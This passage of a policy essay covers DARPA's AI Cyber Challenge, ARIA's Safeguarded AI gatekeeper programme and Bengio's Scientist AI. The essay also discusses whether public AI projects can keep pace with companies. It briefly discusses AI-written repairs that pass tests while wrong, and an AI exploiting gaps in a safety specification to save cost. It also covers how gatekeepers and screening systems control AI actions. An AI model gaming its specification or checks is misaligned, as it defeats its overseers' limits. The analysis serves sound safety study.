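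In March 2024, DARPA gave seven small businesses $1 million each to develop their entries, including Trail of Bits (2024), which built Buttercup. At the semifinal that August, DARPA (2024) chose seven finalists from 42 entrants and awarded them $2 million each. The final offered another $8.5 million, for a total of $29.5 million. DARPA therefore awarded more than 70% of the money before the final, which must have helped universities and small firms stay in the contest. Any team that accepted prize money had to release its system as open source, according to the Open Source Security Foundation's podcast *What's in the SOSS?* (2026).

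### From the semifinal to the final

In the final, the seven systems worked through 54 million lines of code over about 143 hours. The rules strictly prohibited human interaction, as Trail of Bits (2025) recounts. The results come from DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) and the agency's announcement of the semifinal:

| | Semifinal, August 2024 | Final, August 2025 |
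|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 59 | 63 |
| Found | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Repaired | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
| Real flaws found | 1 | 18 |

The percentages are shares of all the planted flaws. Of the flaws they found, the teams repaired 68% in the semifinal and 80% in the final, so most of the improvement was in finding them. The rounds are not strictly comparable, because the organisers changed the rules. In the semifinal, a repair counted only if the same team had first proved the flaw, which handicapped systems that were good at repairing but poor at searching.

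Team Atlanta, which combined Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities, won $4 million. Trail of Bits won $3 million and Theori $1.5 million. Team Atlanta scored almost 80% more than the runner-up, partly because its system kept running during the final, while three others broke down badly. Two of those three may have failed because one program needed about a terabyte of disk space.

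Many of the planted flaws were not especially hard to find. Zhang and colleagues later found 34 of the 63 with ordinary fuzzing alone. They concluded that a system using only standard techniques could have finished in the top three if it had run reliably.

DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task. Its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts any successful proof, repair, verdict or linked report as a task, and several teams often succeeded with the same flaw. The teams spent $359,000 on computing and AI models, or about $8,300 for each of the 43 planted flaws they repaired. This figure is more useful to someone who wants repairs, although it includes the spending of all seven teams and a buyer would need only one system.

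### What happened after the prizes

The teams also found real flaws that the organisers had not planted. DARPA counted 18, for which the teams supplied 11 repairs. CyberScoop reported that all 11 were for Java programs and that the teams repaired none of the real flaws in C. Woeste's *Hack to the Future* reports that engineers later reproduced 27 candidate flaws. Some did not matter, because developers had already changed the code or did not regard that kind of crash as a security problem. One of the affected programs was a health-data tool in which the organisers had planted no flaws.

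All seven teams released their systems. But more than six months after the final, Chin, Kim and colleagues found in *OSS-CRS* that the systems were "largely unusable outside their original teams". The teams had built them for the contest's cloud computers, which the organisers had since shut down. The winning system needed more than 20 virtual machines there. Three finalists had released versions that could run elsewhere, but nobody could easily combine one team's search tool with another's repair tool. The organisers could have avoided much of this by making the last prize payment depend on an outsider running the system on an ordinary computer.

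Chin and colleagues, who include members of Team Atlanta, built a framework called OSS-CRS that runs such systems without the old cloud. The Open Source Security Foundation adopted it in April 2026. It also hosts FuzzingBrain, another finalist's system. The main users so far seem to be the teams themselves, who have pointed their systems at real software:

| | Flaws found | Confirmed by developers | Fixed |
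|---|---|---|---|
| FuzzingBrain | 62 | 43 | 36 |
| Team Atlanta, using OSS-CRS | 25 | 17 | 9 |

Developers have accepted many of the findings. The maintainers of CUPS, a widely used printing system, took fixes from the FuzzingBrain team and thanked it. Other projects thought it too aggressive for a stranger to make first contact by sending an AI-written fix. Teams discussing this at the foundation suggested reporting the flaw first and attaching the fix for the maintainers to consider. The maintainers' caution is understandable, because the curl project, which makes a common tool for transferring data, had closed its bug bounty programme after unconfirmed AI-written reports overwhelmed its reviewers.

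They also have good reason to read every repair. *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* (Diecks, 2026) reports that the OSS-CRS team checked 630 AI-written repairs by hand and found 20 to 40% of them wrong even though they had passed every automated test. Such a repair may stop one crash without removing its cause, or change what the program does in ways the tests don't detect. Someone who understands the program has to catch these errors, and the contest did nothing to increase the number of such people.

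DARPA and ARPA-H set aside only $1.4 million in follow-on money for teams that used their systems on real software. Cybersecurity Dive reported that they had awarded $830,000 of it when this phase ended in March 2026. By then the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, at $10,000 per flaw. Herbie Bradley estimates that an average flaw costs $27,000, so the money was probably well spent wherever developers installed a repair. The winners planned to put most of their prize money into further research or to look for ways to sell their systems.

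### When general models caught up

The contest's specialised systems had only a modest lead over general tools even in 2025. Zhang and colleagues gave the 63 planted flaws to Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, using a model from about the time of the contest. It repaired 33 of them correctly over three runs, for about $120 in AI fees. Its task was easier than the finalists' because the researchers supplied the proofs. Of its repairs that passed the automated tests, 38% were wrong, compared with 16% of Team Atlanta's submitted repairs and 21% of Trail of Bits'.

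Companies have since taken over much of the work. In July 2026 Google began sending developers automatic repairs through OSS-Fuzz, its free testing service for open-source projects. Google's engineers review each repair for now, and projects can opt out (Kilian and Ingram, 2026, *From Finding to Fixing*). In November OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and repairing flaws (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails*). Two of OpenAI's general models beat the hardest hacking test that Britain's AI Security Institute had built (Kovacs, 2026, *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*).

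The contest's systems have always relied on companies' AI models, and about 94% of what the finalists spent on models went to Anthropic and OpenAI. The systems still have value because a team can replace an old model with a new one and keep the rest, including the parts that require a proof for every flaw and test every repair. Zhang and colleagues expect stronger models to make much of the surrounding system simpler. The planted flaws and scoring rules may remain useful longer than the winning system, since any new tool will need to be tested.

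Like the Genesis Mission, though, the contest relied on private suppliers. Only one finalist used an open-source model it had adapted itself. The contest gave teams little reason to try, because adapting a model was expensive and uncertain, while the suppliers' models were ready to use.

### Discoveries that outrun repairs

By March 2026, security executives were warning that AI was finding flaws faster than anyone could fix them (Otto, 2026, *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'*). In August, for example, the security firm Calif used an OpenAI model to find a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language behind about 70% of websites. OpenAI had paid for the audit. Weeks later, Google's Wiz team independently found the same flaw and a second one, using models from OpenAI and Google (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell*). Either flaw could let an intruder run code on a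 server without logging in.

The PHP project released emergency repairs on 21 October, at least seven weeks after the first discovery. Teams in the contest had submitted repairs in an average of 45 minutes. Outside the contest, developers must also test a repair, prepare several versions and coordinate the announcement, and then millions of site owners have to install it. European and British security agencies advised organisations to take systems offline while they waited. Security companies saw attempts to exploit the flaws before the repairs were out (Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors*).

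OpenAI presented the discovery as proof that AI can catch such flaws before criminals do. That is fair, but two groups found the same flaw within weeks of each other, so a criminal might have found it too. Calif used only models on general sale, and thought its knowledge of PHP's history had mattered more than the model. A skilled attacker could have had the same models and knowledge. By April, Team Atlanta had also found flaws in a set of programs that included PHP, but PHP's announcement credits Calif, Wiz and OpenAI with these two.

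The second example concerns cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement on 5 December 2026 that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). Both found them while testing unreleased models and told the US government first. The companies see no immediate threat to the public, and the weaknesses do not affect the newer American standards, which rest on different mathematics.

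The fix in this case is to replace the old cryptography everywhere it is used. Both companies had expected this to take several years in their own systems, but now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. A hospital with old equipment and a small technical staff will probably need much longer.

The companies are withholding their methods and have restricted access to the findings. This is sensible while so many systems remain exposed, and it is hard to see how a contest that must publish its tools could have handled such a discovery. But it leaves two companies and one government knowing far more than everyone else about which systems are at risk. The PHP flaws showed that outsiders can do a great deal with commercially available models, but the cryptographic weaknesses were found using models that outsiders cannot use.

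OpenAI has committed $1 billion in subsidised access to its security programme for defenders who are short of money. That is about 34 times the contest's main prizes, though OpenAI sets the value of the access. A government could not easily outspend such a company on finding flaws, but it could do more by paying people to review repairs and help hospitals install them, which companies have less reason to fund. A new contest could award most of its points for repairs that developers accept and users install. Zhang and colleagues also suggest separate categories for systems that a small team can afford and for open-source models.

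### The mandate questions

The teams had to deliver and publish working systems, and they did. Neither the teams nor DARPA had to make any particular hospital or water company safer. ARPA-H joined to protect hospitals, but the contest measured repairs to copies of software, and it would take several more steps for those repairs to reach a hospital's computers.

The contest was to end with its final in August 2025 even if every system failed, and no rival's progress could have extended it. Its weakness was that the organisers switched off the computers before anyone else could use the systems. A mandate with an end date also needs money and a named owner for whatever remains afterwards.

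The scoring rewarded proofs and repairs, not break-ins, and during the rounds the systems could reach only approved internet services. No rule prevents anyone from adapting the published systems for attack, a danger that Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. Under the cost model for defensive acceleration, publishing the tools makes both attack and defence cheaper, while each repair that developers accept helps only the defenders.

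Participation was wide, and the winning team was partly South Korean. Anyone can read the systems' code. The organisers made a sensible exception to this openness by keeping details of the real flaws private until developers had fixed them or a standard 90 days had passed.

DARPA and its organisers controlled the rules and changed them after the semifinal. But they had little room to expand the contest, because DARPA (2025) published the scoring guide five months before the final and the prize money was fixed. They extended the programme by only seven months and $1.4 million.

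## Safeguarded AI: a state programme for AI that works within proven limits

DARPA's contest showed that an AI-written repair can pass every automated test and still be wrong, because tests cover only the cases someone thought to try. A mathematical proof can cover every case, and a British programme called Safeguarded AI is trying to make such proofs practical for everyday software and, eventually, for systems such as power grids. Its original plan put limits on what the AI could do and on the institution that built it.

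### The agency and its first plan

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) dates from 2023. According to Lewin (2025), in *Ex-DARPA director to lead UK moonshot factory ARIA*, Parliament created the agency by law, with DARPA as the model, and the British science department funds it. ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme has a budget of £59 million, according to the programme's page, *Safeguarded AI*. Work began in mid-2024 and should finish at the end of 2027. David Dalrymple, a software engineer, designed the programme and directed it for almost three years. In early 2026 he handed over to Nora Ammann, who had helped run it from the start, and became its technical adviser.

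The original plan, by Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, was to build a "gatekeeper", a system that lets an AI act only within agreed limits. Frontier models would do much of the work of building it, under the supervision of human experts. Dalrymple divided the programme into three technical areas, each meant to answer a common doubt:

| Area | The doubt | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding: languages and software for writing models and checking proofs | Nobody can define safety in the real world mathematically | ARIA expanded it and renamed it Tooling |
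| Machine learning: AI that provably meets a definition of safety | Such AI would not be competitive | ARIA cancelled it in November 2025 |
| Applications: use by a real organisation | Everyone would use ordinary AI anyway | ARIA turned it towards cybersecurity in 2026 |

### A model, a specification and a checker

The theory comes from *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), whose 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio. The paper proposes surrounding an AI with three components.

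The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect the relevant part of the world. It has to account for events whose odds engineers may know, such as a transformer failure, and events whose odds nobody knows, such as an attack by a hacker. Where the odds are unknown, the model includes a range of possibilities, and any proof must hold for all of them.

The safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable, often as a limit on the probability of harm. Somebody has to choose that limit, so ARIA also planned to fund social scientists to work out how the people affected could help choose it.

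The verifier accepts a plan only if it comes with a proof that the plan meets the specification in the model, or with a reliable upper bound on the chance that it will not. Checking a proof is easy even when finding it is extremely hard, so the AI can search for the proof and a program of a few hundred lines can check it, without anyone having to trust the AI or understand how it found the proof.

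Dalrymple and colleagues rank checkers from level 0, which gives no guarantee, to level 10, where the proof is short enough for people to read. They think strong guarantees need at least level 8. Dalrymple's plan for ARIA would also have accepted level 7, at which estimates are certain to be right only with unlimited computation. This made the programme more practical but weakened the meaning of "guarantee".

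### A power grid with a limit on blackouts

*How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* (Dalrymple, 2025) applies the method to electricity grids. Britain's grid operator spends more than £3 billion a year balancing supply and demand. Its staff cannot tell exactly how close the grid is to a blackout, so they keep extra fossil-fuel plants ready. An AI could plan these reserves more cheaply, but a mistake could be deadly. At least eight people died as a result of the blackout in Spain and Portugal in April 2025.

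Take an invented island where the specification allows at most a 1% chance of a blackout in any year. Each day an AI proposes how much backup power to keep ready. The world model contains three assumptions:

- The main power station fails on 1 day in 1,000.
- The wind falls far short of the forecast on between 1 day in 100 and 1 day in 50. Forecasters cannot agree on a single figure.
- The two events are independent.

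The AI first proposes a cheap plan, with enough backup to cover a wind shortfall but not a failure of the station. The checker rejects the plan because the chance of a blackout is at least 1 in 1,000 each day, or about 31% over a year.

The AI then proposes enough backup for either event, but not for both on the same day. The proof has to hold for the whole range of wind estimates, so it uses the worst figure, 1 in 50. The chance of both events is 1/1,000 × 1/50, or 1 in 50,000 a day. Over 365 days that comes to at most 0.73%, and the checker accepts the plan.

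The proof for the island fits on a few lines. It lists the four possible kinds of day, shows that there is enough backup on three of them, and multiplies two numbers for the fourth. A real grid has far too many combinations to list, so Dalrymple wants an AI to search for the proof.

Once the system is running, its operators must keep checking that the island still matches the model. If the wind began to fall short on 1 day in 20, the proof would no longer apply. The grid would still need a controller, so a simpler backup that keeps larger reserves would have to take over.

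### When the model is wrong

The most obvious objection is that no model of the world is complete. On the island, the assumption most likely to fail is that wind shortfalls and power station failures are independent, because a storm could stop the turbines and damage the station on the same day. If the station fails on 1 in 100 of the days when the wind falls short, the chance of a blackout is about 7% a year, seven times the limit. The proof is still valid, but only for a model that leaves out this effect of storms.

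A more cautious model would include no assumption about how the two events are linked. It would have to allow for the worst case, in which the wind falls short every time the station fails, so the checker would reject the second plan as well. The operator would then have to pay for enough backup to cover both events at once, which could use up the savings that made the AI attractive.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the calculation should include doubt about the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proven to carry no risk in the model is safe over n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For the island, a model that might be wrong on 1 day in 10,000 leaves up to a 3.6% risk of a blackout over a year, even if the proof rules out blackouts. The accepted plan already uses 0.73 percentage points of the permitted 1%. The remaining 0.27 points allow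 the model to fail only about once in 370 years, and no grid operator has records long enough to confirm that. For very rare disasters, the guarantee therefore depends mainly on how well people know the system and only partly on the proof.

They also argue that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that they at least write theirs down. This is a good reply to anyone who prefers testing, because an engineer who reads "the two events are independent" can object that a storm could cause both, but might not notice the same assumption behind a long record of successful tests.

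Another of their replies is less convincing. They argue that an AI must predict the world well to carry out dangerous plans, so if such an AI is possible, a sufficiently accurate world model must be possible too. But a safety proof has to cover everything that might go wrong, which demands a more complete model than finding one dangerous plan that works. The AI's own understanding of the world might also be too complicated for people to audit. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both accurate and understandable. They suggest allowing for a set of possible behaviours instead, which would again make the system more cautious and therefore less useful.

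### What the specification leaves out

The island's specification mentions only blackouts of the whole island. A plan that cut power to the same village every evening to protect everyone else would satisfy it. Engineers could add a rule against that, but an AI trying to save money may then find another gap. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people or machines aim at it.

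Part of the answer is to write specifications that an AI can satisfy completely, so that it gains nothing by pushing further. Other AI systems can also search for cases that one draft specification allows and another forbids, and people can then decide which result they want. These methods should reduce gaps in the specifications, but they cannot show that none remain. Ammann accepts in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* that "a proof is only as strong as the specification it checks against".

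Safety specifications are harder to write for broader tasks. Engineers have written them for aircraft controllers for decades, and Dalrymple and colleagues propose machines that provably cannot make the DNA of certain pathogens. But nobody has a mathematical definition of "harmful advice" that covers everything people ask a chatbot. The method therefore works best for narrow systems, although the greatest fears about AI concern general ones.

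### Whether a limited AI can compete

An AI that must prove its plans safe may lose to one without that requirement. Dalrymple expected this objection and analysed it as a game between two rivals. Each can either race to build unconstrained AI or use very capable AI only with safety guarantees until the most dangerous period has passed.

In his favourable case, the safe route takes ten years, during which AI with guarantees yields about 17% of what unconstrained AI would. After that the players receive the full value. He discounts future gains by 5.33% a year, so receiving the full value from year ten onwards is worth 59% of receiving it from today. The first ten years account for the other 41%, and the safe route yields 17% of that. If unconstrained AI that causes no disaster is worth 100, the safe route is worth 66.

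As a neutral assumption, Dalrymple gives unconstrained AI a 50% chance of ending in a disaster worth 0 to everyone. To complete the example, suppose that the safe route never ends in disaster, that a player who races always beats one who does not, and that the loser of a race keeps half the value.

| | Rival takes the safe route | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Take the safe route | 66 | 25 |
| Race | 50 | 37.5 |

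Each player does best to match its rival, taking the safe route if the rival does and racing if the rival races. Neither gains by breaking an agreement first, so trust matters more here than the inspections that MAGIC would need.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Dalrymple thought that people in 2024 expected the safe route to take about 30 years and yield only 3% of the value along the way. On those assumptions, the safe route would be worth 23, and both sides would rather race. Even in the favourable case, if governments put the chance of disaster at 20%, racing against a cautious rival would be worth 80, more than the 66 from the safe route. They would have to put the chance of disaster above 34% for the agreement to hold without enforcement.

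Dalrymple hoped that a successful demonstration would persuade governments that the safe route could take less than 15 years and yield more than 5% of the value along the way. By May 2026 ARIA had largely given up this hope. Ammann writes in the revised plan, *Safeguarded AI*, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. ARIA also concluded that AI had advanced too fast to keep high-risk dual-use models out of general circulation. A gatekeeper gives no protection against an AI whose owner does not use one, so the programme now concentrates on strengthening the systems that such an AI might attack.

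### How better models changed the programme

The programme's largest award, £18 million or about 30% of the budget, was to go to a non-profit that would adapt frontier models to the gatekeeper method. ARIA had already paid for teams to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals. Shortly before the deadline, Dalrymple told two colleagues that he would probably choose none of them. Every frontier model of the past year had been more capable than he expected, and he now thought that companies would soon produce most of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" The chief executive agreed to stop during a call, according to Dalrymple's account in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025).

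Stopping was probably right. Gary Marcus's proposed institute for teaching machines to read would have faced the same problem, but as an international treaty organisation, it could not have changed course after one call. Ending the award also meant losing valuable safeguards, however. Dalrymple had wanted the institution to work in secret on a secure site, because a recipe for making AI obey any specification would also help people with bad intentions. A board would have decided what to release, with the sole mission of weighing the benefits to humanity against the risks. The companies whose models ARIA now relies on have no obligation to ARIA to follow such a process.

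ARIA moved the £18 million to tooling. According to the list of teams in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, it had already assembled 22 theory projects to jointly write a dissertation-length definition of the languages for models, specifications and proofs. It had also offered £14.2 million for software to use these languages (Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2025)).

The work on physical systems has produced some preparatory results. Nine teams won places in the applications area in April 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in drug supply chains and built mathematical models of their processes. Another, described in PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex*, developed a way to coordinate large numbers of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries within the limits of the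 grid. But ARIA cancelled the next phase, in which teams would have developed such applications further. Dalrymple had promised a demonstration in at least one narrow field where full use would be worth billions of pounds. A demonstration on a power grid now looks unlikely before the programme ends.

Cybersecurity offers quicker results. Software follows exact rules, so it is easier to model completely than the weather. DARPA had shown a decade earlier that formally verified software could withstand determined attackers, even on a helicopter with people on board. The obstacle was the amount of work required. The proof for seL4, the small core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, or roughly 340 lines per person per year.

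AI could make this much cheaper. ARIA's call for cybersecurity proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), cites a 2025 test in which ordinary language models had to write programs and prove that the programs met a given specification. The models succeeded in 82% of tasks in one programming language, 44% in another and 27% in a third.

The call set aside £20 million, and ARIA has since put £22 million into eight projects, which range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. Teams work in eight-week cycles. They build and prove a component for six weeks, outside attackers try to break it for a week, and everyone uses the last week to review the results and choose a new target. The outside attackers are needed because a specification may omit a real route of attack. Proofs also can't stop someone from giving away a password. ARIA estimates that purely technical attacks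 account for only 30 to 40% of the cost of cyberattacks.

Under the original plan, proofs would have limited what an AI could do while running a grid or a factory. After these changes, the proofs in the cybersecurity projects mostly limit what AI-written software can do. The AI itself can be any commercial model, whatever its other abilities.

### Bengio's Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, who had earlier proposed a network of defensive laboratories, wants to limit the AI itself differently, by building a system that explains and predicts events without having goals of its own. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to build what he calls Scientist AI. One part would generate theories to explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities.

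Such a system could also screen another AI's actions and block those that are too risky. Suppose an AI agent proposes to reroute power on the island, where no action may carry more than a 1% risk of a blackout. Scientist AI considers three theories of how the grid works. It gives the first a 70% chance of being right, and under that theory the action is harmless. Under the second, with a 25% chance, the risk is 1%. Under the third, with a 5% chance, it is 20%. The average risk is 0.25% + 1% = 1.25%, so the system blocks the action, which it would have allowed if it had used only the most probable theory.

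ARIA's original method relies on a model that people have audited, while Scientist AI would learn its own theories. Scientist AI is therefore better suited to questions for which nobody can write down a full model, but its guarantee is weaker. Dalrymple and colleagues explain that a neural network can approximate the correct probabilities for a set of theories, and that the approximation should improve with more computing. But an operator deciding today still needs to know how far off the current estimate is.

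Having no goals also doesn't fully limit what the system can be used to do. Someone could repeatedly ask it which of a thousand actions would make them richest and carry out the answer. The person and the system together would behave much like an agent, so LawZero would need rules about who may use the system and for what.

LawZero started with about $30 million from philanthropists and foundations, less than half of ARIA's budget for Safeguarded AI. It had indirect public support through Mila, the partly government-funded research institute that Bengio founded, which helped set it up. Scientist AI therefore began as a private project with a public purpose, and its founder and board decide whether it keeps to that purpose.

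### The mandate questions

ARIA's programme must deliver an open-source toolkit and working examples of proven software. Ammann defines success as "credible proof points" on systems that matter, without saying how many or how large. The eight-week targets are much easier to judge because each team declares what it will prove and outsiders then attack the result.

The programme ends in 2027, whatever other countries or companies have achieved by then. ARIA appoints its directors for three years, with a possible two-year extension, so that they feel pressure to produce results (ARIA, *Term-limited by design*, 2026). Ammann has not yet settled who will maintain the toolkit afterwards. Nobody had planned maintenance for the tools from DARPA's contest, and they became hard to use.

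ARIA's published plans don't forbid any AI capability. Dalrymple even hopes that AI companies will use the toolkit to train their next models, since models that are better at proofs would make the tools more useful. He calls this a "win-win". But a model that reasons better about code would probably also be better at finding flaws in it, so a safety programme may help make frontier models more capable.

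Universities, companies and non-profit organisations can apply. The tools are open to everyone by default, though teams may keep parts of their applications private for commercial or security reasons. ARIA does not let the same organisation both build a system and attack it.

A programme director can redirect the work with the agreement of ARIA's chief executive, which is far easier than amending CERN's convention. This flexibility saved ARIA from spending £18 million on abilities that companies were about to develop. It also let ARIA drop the strictest safeguards in the original plan, the secure site and the independent board, along with the award they were meant to govern.

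## Whether bounded projects can win support and keep up

ARIA cancelled the largest award in Safeguarded AI because companies were about to build much of what it would have paid for. Companies could make other public projects redundant too, since they have far more money and release better models every few months. A project with a limited mission also needs a government that will keep paying for it while others warn that a rival is about to win.

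### How much the companies spend

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend up to $740 billion on data centres, chips and other equipment in 2026. Amazon plans to spend $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*).

| Public project | Budget | Time the four companies take to spend as much |
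|---|---|---|
| AI Cyber Challenge, all prizes | $29.5 million | 21 minutes |
| Safeguarded AI | £59 million | 56 minutes |
| Grimm's virus detection, one year | $100 million | 71 minutes |
| EFAI, starting budget | €1 billion | 14 hours |
| Genesis Mission, federal "commitments" | $5 billion | 2.5 days |
| The Centre for Future Generations' institute, three years | €31.5 billion | 18 days |

The conversions assume $1.15 to the euro and $1.33 to the pound. The comparison is rough because some of the public sums cover several years and some company spending, such as Amazon's on warehouses, has little to do with frontier models.

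No project in the table could outspend the companies, but almost no government that chose to race could either. The United States spends roughly $1 trillion a year on defence, more than any other country, and matching the four companies' spending would take about three-quarters of that. A publicly funded race is therefore even less realistic for most countries than a bounded project. The United States could enter a race by directing or absorbing its companies, as Leopold Aschenbrenner expects, but Belgium and Canada have no such companies.

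The gap matters much less for a project that isn't trying to build the best model, because its budget only has to cover the cost of its own task. One per cent of what the four companies spend in 2026 would fund Simon Grimm's virus detection programme for 74 years.

The companies' spending may not last, either. Of the five largest spenders (the four above and SpaceX), all but Microsoft spent more cash in the third quarter than their operations brought in. Companies in the Nasdaq 100 lost more than $1 trillion in value on 30 October, partly because of worries about this. Several banks still expect AI investment to reach $1 trillion in 2027. If the boom ended, a public laboratory could buy chips and hire engineers more cheaply, but one that relied on a single company's models might lose its supplier.

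### What a year's delay costs

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, times skilled people on each task, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. It calls this length the model's time horizon and uses it to measure progress. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months and that the best public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours.

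If a project's models are L months behind the leading models, the leading models can handle tasks 2^(L/3.6) times as long. If the lag is one year, they can handle tasks about ten times as long.

| Delay | Task length relative to the leaders | If the leaders manage 27 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 56% | 15 hours |
| 6 months | 31% | 8.5 hours |
| 1 year | 10% | 2.7 hours |
| 2 years | 1% | 16 minutes |

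The result is similar for an actual model. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Fifteen months later, the best public models could handle tasks about 12 times as long. The formula predicts 18 times, but progress was slower in 2025 and METR has since changed its set of tasks.

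A constant delay does much less harm to a mission with a fixed goal than to one that depends on outperforming an opponent. Suppose a laboratory needs a model that can do a 40-hour task. At the current pace, the leaders will have one in about two months, and a laboratory that stays a year behind will have one in about 14 months. Its result will be a year late, but the leaders' later progress won't make that result less useful. A laboratory that has to beat an opponent that has a newer model will be at a disadvantage for as long as the delay lasts.

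Projects can also fall behind by keeping the same model. If a three-year programme never replaces the model it picks on its first day, the leaders will have gone through ten doublings by the end, a gap of about a thousand times. Its managers should therefore be free to change models without asking a legislature to change the mission.

### How far to trust the calculation

The estimate that a year's delay makes time horizons ten times shorter is more reliable than the horizons in hours. The pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. If the 3.6-month doubling time changed by 10%, a year's delay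 would make horizons 8 to 13 times shorter. The analyst could not rule out an error in the trend from METR hiring better people to time its harder tasks.

Some tenfold gaps are also harder to close than others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician William Fithian (2026) studied 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Raising a system's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The gap between a public project with a horizon of 2.7 hours and a competitor with one of 27 hours is well outside the easy range.

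The larger doubt is whether the tasks resemble the work a public project does. They mostly involve software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can score. METR warns that AI does worse on messier work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared forecasts based on METR's measure with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the forecast task lengths were 33 times as long as OpenAI saw in its own work and 41 times as long as Google did. Naam reports that the gap is growing, which suggests that a year's delay matters less in an actual research laboratory than in METR's tests.

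The research group Epoch AI found in *Have AI capabilities accelerated* that the recent acceleration in AI capabilities is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers and companies can therefore train models intensively. So a year's delay probably hurts a cybersecurity project most and may matter much less to a project on crop disease.

### Which missions need the best models

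Some missions require a public frontier model. The middle-power partnership is supposed to protect its members if a foreign country cuts off their access to the best AI, and models rented from that country cannot provide that protection. Dimitris Koukoulopoulos wants scientists to have systems as good as those the companies keep for themselves, but no supplier sells such systems. Projects of this kind face the full tenfold penalty and have to compete with the $740 billion. MAGIC avoids this only because it would come with a ban on everyone else's frontier training.

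Far more missions need a very good model but don't need to own it. The finalists in DARPA's contest rented theirs, and Herbie Bradley could do the same to translate old software into Rust. ARIA now does this for proofs. Safety researchers who want to study the strongest models also mostly need access, though to study dangers that appear before release they would need an agreement with the company as well as a subscription. When a rented model improves, the public project improves too, without having to do the research itself.

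Other missions depend mainly on data, experiments or getting people to use what already exists. Grimm's programme is limited by how many nasal swabs it takes from travellers. The European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026) promised AI initiatives in health, transport, farming and food, advanced manufacturing, and defence and space, chosen partly because "we have the data". A better general model would help with all of these, but could not make up for missing hospital records or manufacturers who refuse to install the software.

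When a project with a limited mission fails, no rival exposes the failure by overtaking it, so its funders have to check whether anyone uses the results. Euronews' *Can the EU's GenAI ambitions survive contact with reality?* (2026) warned of "AI-washing" projects that promise innovation and deliver little, as some EU-backed schemes did in the past.

In an invented case of software repair, the newest model finds a flaw in one day, while a year-old model takes ten. Developers and users then need 60 days to review and install the repair. The whole process takes 70 days with the older model instead of 61, about 15% longer. If a criminal with the newest model starts looking on the same day, users are exposed for 69 days instead of 60. Halving the review and installation time would save 30 days, more than three times the nine days saved by using the newest model.

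This favours spending on installation, but only for flaws that both models can find. If the old model misses a flaw, the defenders won't start the repair until someone else reports it or exploits it. Cyber defenders should therefore rent the newest model they can get and spend most of the public money on the 60 days of installation.

### The price of renting

A project that rents its models risks price increases and the retirement of models it uses, as the Genesis Mission does, and a foreign customer can also lose access altogether. In June 2026, the US government took two models offline for 18 days. A European project that depended on one of them and had no substitute would have lost about 5% of its working year.

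That is a real drawback, but a smaller one than working every day with a model that is a year behind. An ordinary research project can protect itself most cheaply by renting the best model and keeping an open-weight one on its own computers for emergencies. The contract could require the supplier to keep a given version available until the project ends, and the project could test a second supplier's model every few months so that it could switch within days.

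The 5% calculation is misleading for defence. Governments are most likely to cut off access during a crisis, and a hospital network under attack may need its tools during those 18 days. A defensive project should practise working with its weaker emergency model and choose tasks that model can finish, even if slowly.

A country that depends on others for AI also loses knowledge. Nicole Lemke, a researcher at the think tank interface, told Soares and Jahangir that Europe doesn't need to win the race to scale up models, but needs enough expertise in models and hardware to keep its advantages in applied AI. This is a sensible reason for a modest public laboratory. People who have trained models themselves are harder for a supplier to mislead, and they can learn a lot from a model well below the frontier.

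### Whether fear of a rival leaves room for anything else

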